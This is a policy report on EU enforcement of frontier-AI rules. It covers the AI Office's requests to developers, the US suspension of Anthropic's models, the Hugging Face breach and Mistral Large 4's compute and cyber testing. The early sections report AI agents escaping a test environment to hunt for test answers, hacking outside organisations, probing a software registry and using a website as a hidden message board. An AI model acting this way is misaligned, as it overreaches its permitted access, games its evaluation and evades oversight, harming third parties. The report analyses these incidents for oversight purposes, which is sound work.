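The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were headed "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked how developers protect their models and buildings against theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

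Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, starting with those that had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

The AI Office asked its more serious questions in October. During the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that officials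 asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk, they also asked about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. An investigation would come about five months after the first disclosure. EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX far faster, but it had two crashes to act on, while the AI Office had mostly the companies' own accounts.

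### Whether the Act reaches a model that is still being tested

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both escapes happened during tests, so the lawyers Constantin cites argue that the Act does not cover them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether it does.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. There is a good case for this view, because the exemption lets researchers experiment without paperwork on the assumption that a model under test affects nobody outside the laboratory. That assumption fails when a model breaks into another company's network. However, the exemption is worded in terms of the stage of development and does not mention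 harm, and courts may be reluctant to let officials fine a company for conduct that lawmakers chose to exempt. A court might also treat an unreleased model differently from one that the developer was testing after release.

The answer affects European developers as well as American ones. If the exemption covers escapes, a model trained in a publicly funded gigafactory could cause the same kind of harm before release, and the AI Office would have little power over its developer.

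### What OpenAI did not report

The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and as a Commission spokesperson confirmed, it did not formally report what its agents did in May 2026 to RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers discovered the episode and published their findings in September. They believe the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit vulnerabilities.

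OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, that interpretation may be correct, but the AI Office could not have judged this until outsiders published their findings.

### Has any European developer faced the same questions?

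The public record does not show that any European company has received a request from the Commission. Virkkunen declined to name the companies that received the security questions in August. She told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them and others had not, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some providers. Euractiv asked Mistral, among others, whether the Commission had contacted it and got no immediate reply. In October Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could include European companies but does not confirm that any received one.

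The copyright requests probably reached European firms. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received information requests, and few countries outside Europe have that many developers selling models in the EU. The only disclosed recipients of the October questions about escaped models are OpenAI and Anthropic.

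An American executive could understandably suspect that the rules are aimed at foreigners. The official who signs off on enforcement is also responsible for technological sovereignty, and the named targets are American. The Commission's explanation that it already talks closely with some providers could describe a European firm on friendly terms with its regulator. German approval authorities also talked often with Volkswagen before its emissions cheating was exposed.

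The counterargument is that the two companies drew scrutiny because each had announced that its models had attacked outside organisations, while no European developer has disclosed anything similar. Rules for the most capable models will mostly affect American companies as long as American companies build most of those models. The Commission has also not been especially harsh. By early December it had fined neither company, and its only known action over RubyGems was to contact OpenAI.

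This reply is convincing for the October questions but weaker for the August ones, which did not depend on any incident. Questions about theft and outside evaluators could go to any developer above the threshold. The Commission could settle the matter by naming the companies that received the questions, which would reveal no trade secrets.

### The people who check the answers

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. The safety unit was still far short of the target of 100 staff that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had endorsed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps the Office, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model.

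The Office pays outside contractors for some of the skills it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for topics such as chemical and biological risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. That is about 0.03% of the sum planned for gigafactories. The ratio alone proves little because computers cost more than evaluators, but a few million euros more would make a visible difference to the evaluators and hardly any to the gigafactories.

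The European Commission has also recruited 60 experts to the Scientific Panel, which can warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. The selection rules allow at most three nationals of any one country, and 13 of the 60 come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio. This makes it harder for one government to use the panel to protect a company from its own country. Some members, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, work for organisations that test models for the large developers, so the panel has links to the companies it helps to examine. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which helps outsiders judge such cases.

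The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts like these can do much to help a supervisor ask good questions. They are less help in checking the answers, because that takes access to the model and weeks of work, and most panel members have other jobs.

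Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By Uuk's account, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify details such as computing power used and evaluation results. They wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

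The complaint is largely fair, as the RubyGems case and the diesel scandal show. But the AI Office can demand access to a model, a kind of access that European car authorities rarely sought in any useful form, and it has had only four months to use this power. The signatories also argued that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies. This may be true, but an American company that suspects enforcement is meant to favour its European rivals could quote it as evidence.

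### The Dublin summit

The 27 EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first in-depth discussion of AI. Beforehand, they were due to hear from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the European AI champion Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI.

The agenda began with funding and red tape, according to Stanciuc. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider sovereignty ambitions and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. Emmanuel Macron asked for European AI companies to have computing power, capital and customers within Europe, and Xinhua's account does not mention him asking for lighter safety rules. António Costa, the president of the European Council, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said that leaders would return to AI governance in February 2027.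 Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, concluded that investment questions remained unresolved. Safety questions were, in effect, also unresolved, because the leaders did little more than set a date to discuss them.

On 30 November the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a plan that called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Snabe works unpaid and chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial AI. The newsletter *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, from eco, mentions critics' concern about conflicts of interest. Faster certification would not directly affect frontier models, because certification in the AI Act applies to high-risk products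 and no authority certifies frontier models.

### Deregulation, or a choice of which rules to delay

Csernatoni's view that competition with the United States and China is pushing the EU to give up safeguards fits the high-risk rules well. Draghi, the signatories of the July letter and others who asked for a delay cited competitiveness, and they got most of what they wanted within a year. The view also fits the liability directive, although disagreement over the text had stalled it for more than two years.

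It does not fit the frontier rules. Companies, including Europe's best-known AI company, signed a request to delay those too, and the Commission refused. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her call is compatible with her plans for gigafactories, since a slower frontier would be easier to catch, but it suggests she does not think frontier safety rules are holding Europe back.

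A less flattering explanation is that the EU relaxed the rules that cost Europeans money and kept the ones that cost foreigners money. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the frontier duties fall mainly on a few American companies. European industry's influence on the Omnibus makes this motive plausible. But the delay helped American sellers of recruitment and medical software as much as European ones, and the frontier duties apply to companies of any nationality. The EU also had a practical reason to delay only the high-risk rules, because the standards for them were not ready, whereas the Code was ready on time, or nearly so.

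If the EU kept the frontier rules only because they cost Europeans little, its support for them should weaken once they apply to a European model and the developer has to pay for evaluations, security and outside testers.

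## The June 2026 suspension of American models and the argument over building European ones

Most of the models covered by the EU's frontier rules are American, and in June 2026 a US government order took two of the strongest offline for all users, including Europeans. In July, a company investigating a break-in by an AI agent found that the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its work. Supporters of European AI had mostly argued for it on grounds of economics and independence, but after these events they could also argue for it on safety grounds.

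### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

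Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter, says it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used that power before. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access.

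Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said his letter gave no details, and it understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak is more worrying if a hostile intelligence service might use it.

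Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models kept working. Later accounts often mention only European customers, though American customers lost the same models at the same time. For example, Jo Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* says that Washington cut off European access, and a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), describes banks, hospitals and ministries in Europe losing their best tools.

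Nationality did affect how access was restored. On 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations and their foreign staff but kept it for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes the approved organisations as American. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, both American and foreign.

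### Was the suspension a safety measure?

If a model can help a hostile state break into networks, an authority concerned with safety should be able to withdraw it. It is doubtful whether Fable 5 was such a model. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but it also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which the department could easily have denied.

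The order also harmed safety. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to Lutnick that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The government may also have had a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would treat a leading AI company it favored.

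Even so, the suspension led to new safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and threat reports before publication. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and he can reimpose them. Developers have much the same obligations under the AI Act. The US government got these promises within three weeks because Anthropic is in its jurisdiction, although some of them extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

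A European order to reduce a systemic risk would need more preparation, starting with an evaluation of the model. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence when it switched the models off.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the break-in began with an uploaded dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the platform's data-processing software. An AI agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. The company had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). According to the Bulletin of the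 Atomic Scientists (2026), the escaped models were looking for the answers to their tests.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the agent's actions with frontier models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data never left the company's systems.

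David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American models should not have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle freely, because the limits make American companies less competitive (Fortune (2026)). This is an American version of the speed claim. Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. The company benefits from this advice because its business depends on open models, but the reasoning does not depend on that interest.

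Hugging Face is American, so nationality had nothing to do with the blocked requests. A European model behind a similar filter would have blocked them too. The case partly supports the openness claim, because a downloadable model made one company safer, but attackers can download the same model.

### What defenders and evaluators need

| How a defender gets a model | Can a filter block the work? | Can a foreign government cut it off? | Can an authority withdraw it if it proves dangerous? |
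|---|---|---|---|
| Public American service, such as Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted American programme, such as Mythos 5 | Less often | Yes | Yes |
| Service run by a European developer | Yes, unless it vets defenders | Only through its chip or cloud suppliers | Yes |
| Open weights on the defender's own machines | No | Not the copy already downloaded | No |

The power to withdraw a model made Fable 5 unreliable for a European hospital, but safety rules rely on the same power when a model turns out to be dangerous. Europe could have a model that only an authority answerable to European courts can withdraw, and this is the best safety argument for a European developer that keeps its weights closed. Open weights protect defenders from losing access more completely and cheaply, but nobody can recall them, and Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that Europe would swap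 an American dependency for a Chinese one.

A capable European model could serve defenders, but it would not help evaluators, who need access to the particular model they have to judge. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the June order, as worded, also covered the institute's foreign staff. If the AI Office had been evaluating Fable 5 that month under its later powers, Anthropic would have had to defy either Washington or Brussels.

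### *Europe 2031* and guaranteed access

One day before the order, a group of AI researchers and policy experts published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about Europe's decline. *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the scenario had projected such a restriction for 2029. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%, against 80% for the United States, and considers it unlikely that Europe can still compete in language models. It proposes that Europe build data centres on a huge scale, partly with American companies, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models, and that it form a small coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

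Their safety argument is that defence has to keep up with attack. In the story, a powerful open model sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the organisations that pay are those that had moved to weaker European providers. The Hugging Face case is some evidence against this, because a non-frontier model was good enough to analyse an attack by frontier models. But analysing logs afterwards is easier than stopping an attack under way, and a single case cannot settle the question.

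In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, doubts the guarantees. She calculates that the scenario's goal of 15% of world AI computing power by 2031 would require 55 gigawatts in Europe, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, these data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more electricity than Germany consumed in 2024. American cloud companies would want tax breaks and looser environmental rules in return. In the scenario itself, Washington cuts Europe's supply when capacity runs short, which suggests that a guarantee would last only while the Americans had capacity to spare.

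This strategy could both help and hinder safety regulation. The coalition could use its leverage to demand safer models, as the authors suggest. But the Commission would be in a poor position to fine companies while asking them for access, and Kaltheuner adds that decisions about the models' safety and who may audit them would still be made elsewhere or be open to negotiation.

### "Build or surrender"

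KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) summarises an essay that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, published on LinkedIn on 15 October. Mensch compares Europe's dependence on foreign AI to its earlier mistake with the internet, and says it now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He argues that a model's owner can change its price, restrict its uses and withdraw versions, and cites the June suspension as an example. He considers open models only a partial answer, because users can keep what they have downloaded but have no say in later releases or their licences. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he writes. He believes a state must be able to examine and adapt the systems it uses and rely on continued access to them.

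Mensch wants more capital and plans to increase Mistral's computing capacity sixfold within a year (Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*), so he has much to gain if people believe him. His argument about withdrawal is still sound, but it gives less support for any view on who should build the replacement. As KIberblick points out, a company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still depends on someone else's model, though under a different legal regime.

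The first of Mensch's three conditions, being able to examine a model, helps those who judge its risks. The second, being able to adapt it, helps hospitals but also criminals. The third, a promise that the model will remain available, is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to recall it. If Mistral became Europe's only fallback, a regulator that found a dangerous fault in its model would be in the position of the French nuclear authority over the Flamanville reactor vessel. In 2023 Mensch argued that safety was the job of those who build products with a model, but that would be harder to defend for a model that ministries depend on.

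### Using frontier models without building them

In her September State of the Union speech, Ursula von der Leyen said that Europeans could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it themselves, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Her Commission was meanwhile paying for gigafactories and supporting a European consortium that was training a large model. Her view has a clear advantage for safety, because if no European firm is at the frontier, the strictest duties fall on foreign firms and nobody in Brussels has a reason to soften them to help a European company. Europe would also lose less from the pacing of frontier models that she has called for.

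Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells lawyers AI tools built entirely on bought models. He calls a competitive European frontier laboratory very unrealistic and wants money spent on putting the technology to use. When asked, he said that of course it was a disadvantage for Europe to get the newest models later than the United States, according to 虎嗅网. That admission weakens his case more than he seems to allow, because his company's access depends on decisions in Washington and San Francisco. It also gives firms like his a reason to resist any European rule that makes American developers delay their releases. But these firms also need documentation from those developers, which is why smaller European technology firms wanted obligations placed on model makers in 2023.

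Caudron would go further and leave the race. He thinks the previous generation of models is enough for most tasks, and recommends useful, often open-weight models. He also rejects the bargain in *Europe 2031*, because American systems remain under American law even in European data centres, so nobody can guarantee access to them. The June order supports him on this point. His claim about capability is convincing for translation and office work, but less so for cyber defence, where the capability needed depends on the attacker's tools. He also argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. This argument does not cover criminals, or accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which nobody had ordered.

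If Europe relied on open-weight models, the AI Office could study them without permission and would know more about the models Europeans use, but it would lose its power to withdraw them. Much of the burden of safety would pass to the companies and public bodies that run the models, many of which have never tested one for dangerous capabilities.

### Bargaining with factories

The policy writer Anton Leicht proposes a different kind of exchange, which Caffarra (2026) summarises and then attacks in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. American laboratories would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply the data and know-how. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily break the agreement.

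Competition economist Cristina Caffarra replies in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that bargaining power depends on having alternatives. A factory that has built one company's model into all its systems no longer has any, and she thinks no contract can protect it for long. She wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure.

The June order exposes a weakness in Leicht's proposal that Caffarra's argument about profits only partly covers. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, but the government stopped it, so even a perfectly drafted contract with an American laboratory would not have helped. Leicht could answer that leverage works on governments too, and that Washington gave way within three weeks. But the recorded pressure came mainly from Anthropic and from executives at companies such as Adobe and Google, not from Europe.

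Caffarra's solution also has a weakness. If Europe mainly needs alternatives, Chinese open-weight models already provide some, and she says they have narrowed the gap with the American frontier. European computing centres could run them without a European frontier model. Leicht's exchange poses a more immediate safety problem. Europe would first concede rules on industrial data, and once access depends on continued goodwill, the AI Act's duties on frontier models would be an obvious second concession.

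### Can Europe regulate models it does not build?

A critique of *Europe 2031* from the National University of Singapore argues that "rules without capacity become dependence management rather than sovereignty." This is partly true. A region without frontier developers has no domestic company to protect, and neither did the countries without a large airliner industry that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. But those countries could lease other aircraft. If a region's hospitals and banks have no replacement for an American model, its regulator has less freedom than the law gives it, because the US government has shown that it can have the model switched off.

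A usable fallback model would restore much of that freedom, even if it were not the best in the world. A proposal in Lawfare applies the idea of nuclear latency, in which a country keeps the means to build a weapon without building one. Europe would keep the people, chips and institutions needed to produce a good-enough model quickly in a crisis. This would cost much less than staying at the frontier permanently, but unused skills decay, as the welding problems at the Flamanville nuclear reactor in France showed.

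Officials' lack of knowledge is a separate problem. *Europe 2031* says that most European civil servants may not use frontier systems, for data-protection reasons, so many of those who write and enforce the rules have little practical experience of them. Governments could change that without training models, which is also how the British institute built its expertise. A European developer that trails the frontier would add some trained staff, but the most dangerous capabilities would still appear first in foreign models. Another order like Lutnick's could also quickly cancel Anthropic's offer of Mythos to the AI Office.

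## Mistral Large 4: a European open-weight model under the frontier rules

In his October essay, Arthur Mensch wrote that a state must be able to examine and adapt the AI systems it uses and be sure of keeping access to them. Two weeks later his company, Mistral, published the weights of a model meant to meet those conditions. Mistral Large 4 is also probably big enough to fall under the AI Act's frontier duties, which Mistral campaigned against in 2023. If it does, the AI Office has to supervise a model whose published weights nobody can withdraw, made by the company that European leaders most want to succeed.

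### From preview to download

Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026, running the model on its own servers, where it could moderate customers' requests. Over the same weeks, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities were to red-team the model with less moderation and more hacking ability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Mistral withheld the weights for the first 23 days, and the Code of Practice gives this kind of delay as an example of a safety measure.

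Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, as promised. By then, three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks, had raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Any findings from outside testing in early October therefore apply to a version much weaker at coding than the one now available to download. Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) mentions that testing with governments and companies helped improve the model's performance, which is a different purpose from deciding whether to release it.

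Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed one needs four. An office computer is far too weak to run either version, but a bank, a ministry or a criminal group that can rent a server could easily do so.

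Mistral Large 4 trails the frontier in general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 26 points on its overall index, against 32 for the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. It narrowly led the open models on some coding tests.

### Mistral's case for sovereignty

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. It also runs a European service under European law, without other digital providers. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for business continuity (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). They remember the June suspension of Fable 5, and Stock argued that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access".

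He is right about copies that customers have already downloaded, but the licence complicates the rest of his claim. Mistral lets anyone use, modify, retrain and pass on the model, commercially or not, except that a company selling access to models as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4. Cornelißen points out that this affects European cloud providers as well as American ones. A hospital that cannot afford the eight expensive American chips to run the model itself will probably rent it from such a provider, so its access will still depend on the provider's agreement with Mistral.

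Mistral published the previous model, Large 3, in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence without such an exception. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that three days into the preview, Mistral had not filled in the licence or the release date for the weights in the documentation.

### An estimate of the training compute

The AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their peak speed that they achieved gives an estimate. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so:

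3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

This is an estimate, not a figure from Mistral, and its four inputs vary in quality. The number of chips is solid. Stock's figure of a 10-megawatt cluster implies about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, which is reasonable once cooling and networking are included. The speed is Nvidia's peak for this generation of chips at 16-bit precision, and a developer that trained partly at 8-bit precision could have gone faster. The 35% almost exactly matches the share implied by Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024.

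The duration is the weakest input, because two months on the whole cluster is an assumption. The table shows how much it matters, in units of 10^25 operations:

| Length of training | 20% of peak speed | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 60 days | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

A two-month run crosses the threshold at about 20% of peak speed. At 35%, the cluster gets there in five weeks.

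A different method gives a less certain answer. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10^11 operations per token for Large 4. At that rate, its main training alone would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With that amount, Large 4 would have used 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, which would put Large 4 just above the threshold.

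The token method leaves out synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment, which Recital 111 of the Act counts. The last three weeks of reinforcement learning could have added up to 6 × 10^24 operations if they had occupied the whole cluster at 35%, but they certainly added less, because Mistral was also running the public preview on the same infrastructure. Together, the two methods make it more likely than not that Large 4 crossed the threshold. Because the Commission allows a 30% tolerance in estimates, Mistral could honestly report a figure below the threshold if the true total was 1.3 × 10^25, but not if it was 1.7 × 10^25.

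### How Mistral classifies the model

Mistral's legal pages list Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", the Act's ordinary category, and offer its documentation for download. That classification is plausible because Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 older-generation chips, which would have needed nearly four months at 35% of peak speed to reach 10^25 operations.

It is unclear how the company classifies Large 4 or whether it has notified the Commission. A company that plans its training runs usually knows before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, so if the estimate above is right, the two-week notification deadline probably passed before the preview opened. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should eventually be able to find the answer there.

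Mistral could also have notified the Commission and argued that Large 4 does not match the most advanced models. Large 4 scored 26 points on the general index against 59 for the leader, so the argument would be reasonable. It is weakest for hacking, because Mistral advertised the preview as one of the five strongest models in the world on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, and large-scale cyberattacks are one of the Code's four risks.

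The open-source exemption is unlikely to cover Large 4, even if the model is below the threshold. Mistral's special licence for hosting companies looks like a paid condition that disqualifies a model, though this would be arguable if Mistral charged nothing for it. Large 3, released under Apache 2.0, would have met the exemption's standard. By tightening its licence, Mistral has therefore probably taken on the two documentation duties that the exemption would have spared it.

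That should not be a great burden for Mistral, which already publishes such documentation for its previous model. The systemic-risk duties would be a much heavier burden.

It is unclear whether Mistral has published a safety framework that covers Large 4 and sets out capability tiers with matching safeguards. In Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies promised to publish such frameworks. The Code also requires a framework, but companies must publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so a company can comply without publishing any of it. The AI Office could therefore know much more about Large 4 than outsiders do.

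Mistral kept to its own schedule, which suggests that the frontier rules did not delay Large 4. But if the company treated it as an ordinary model, the release does not show whether those rules would have slowed it down. Stock gave a more convincing reason for Europe's position when he called Mistral's 10 megawatts "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

### What the cyber scores measure

Mistral has built much of its case for Large 4 on cybersecurity, and it has published several results:

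| Test | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding, reproducing and repairing flaws) | 51% | Artificial Analysis, an independent firm |
| CyberGym-E2E, a part of that index (reproducing a real flaw and patching it) | 82% in the preview, 79% on release | Part of Artificial Analysis's index, with scores published by Mistral |
| Cybench (40 exercises from security competitions) | 93% in the preview | Published by Mistral |
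| Refusing malicious cyber requests | 96.6% | Mistral, using prompts from three public test sets |

The first result is the most reliable. Artificial Analysis's tests support some of Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but not all of them, although LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judges that they support the company's claims. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cyber work, but in the chart in Mistral's own announcement, two Chinese open models score higher, MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57%.

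Large 4's 82% was the highest score of any model on that test, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. The comparison therefore shows that Large 4 is more willing to do the work, but not which model would do it best if all of them tried. Mistral has a good argument for willingness, since a defender often has to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will repair it. Hugging Face had this trouble with refusals in July. But reproducing a flaw is also how an attacker starts, and a model cannot check whether the person asking owns the software.

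Mistral ran its own test of refusal rates, using the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Large 4 refused 96.6% of them, compared with 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Large 4 therefore answered about one malicious request in 30, and a user who is refused can rephrase the request. Because the prompts are public, developers can more easily train their models to refuse those particular ones. The 96.6% figure also does not apply to altered copies of Large 4.

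According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, Mistral noticed during the preview that Large 4 could potentially help with real attacks, though the model refused attempts on live targets in the requests Mistral monitored. The company made this candid admission when it published the weights, and promised to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. However, Mistral can monitor requests only on its own servers. As Cornelißen notes, people who run their own copy will get the stronger safeguards only if they download a newer version, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

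Mistral is also preparing a separate variant for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Only vetted corporate partners will get it, and they may use it only on their own systems or with the owner's explicit consent. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5. Mistral evidently accepts that some hacking ability should go only to people it has checked. But the licence lets anyone retrain the public model, so a capable group could train it toward similar abilities without Mistral's approval.

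### What outsiders can inspect, keep and adapt

People who have downloaded Large 4 can keep, study and retrain their copy, whatever happens in Paris or Washington. An academic group can look for faults in the model without asking permission.

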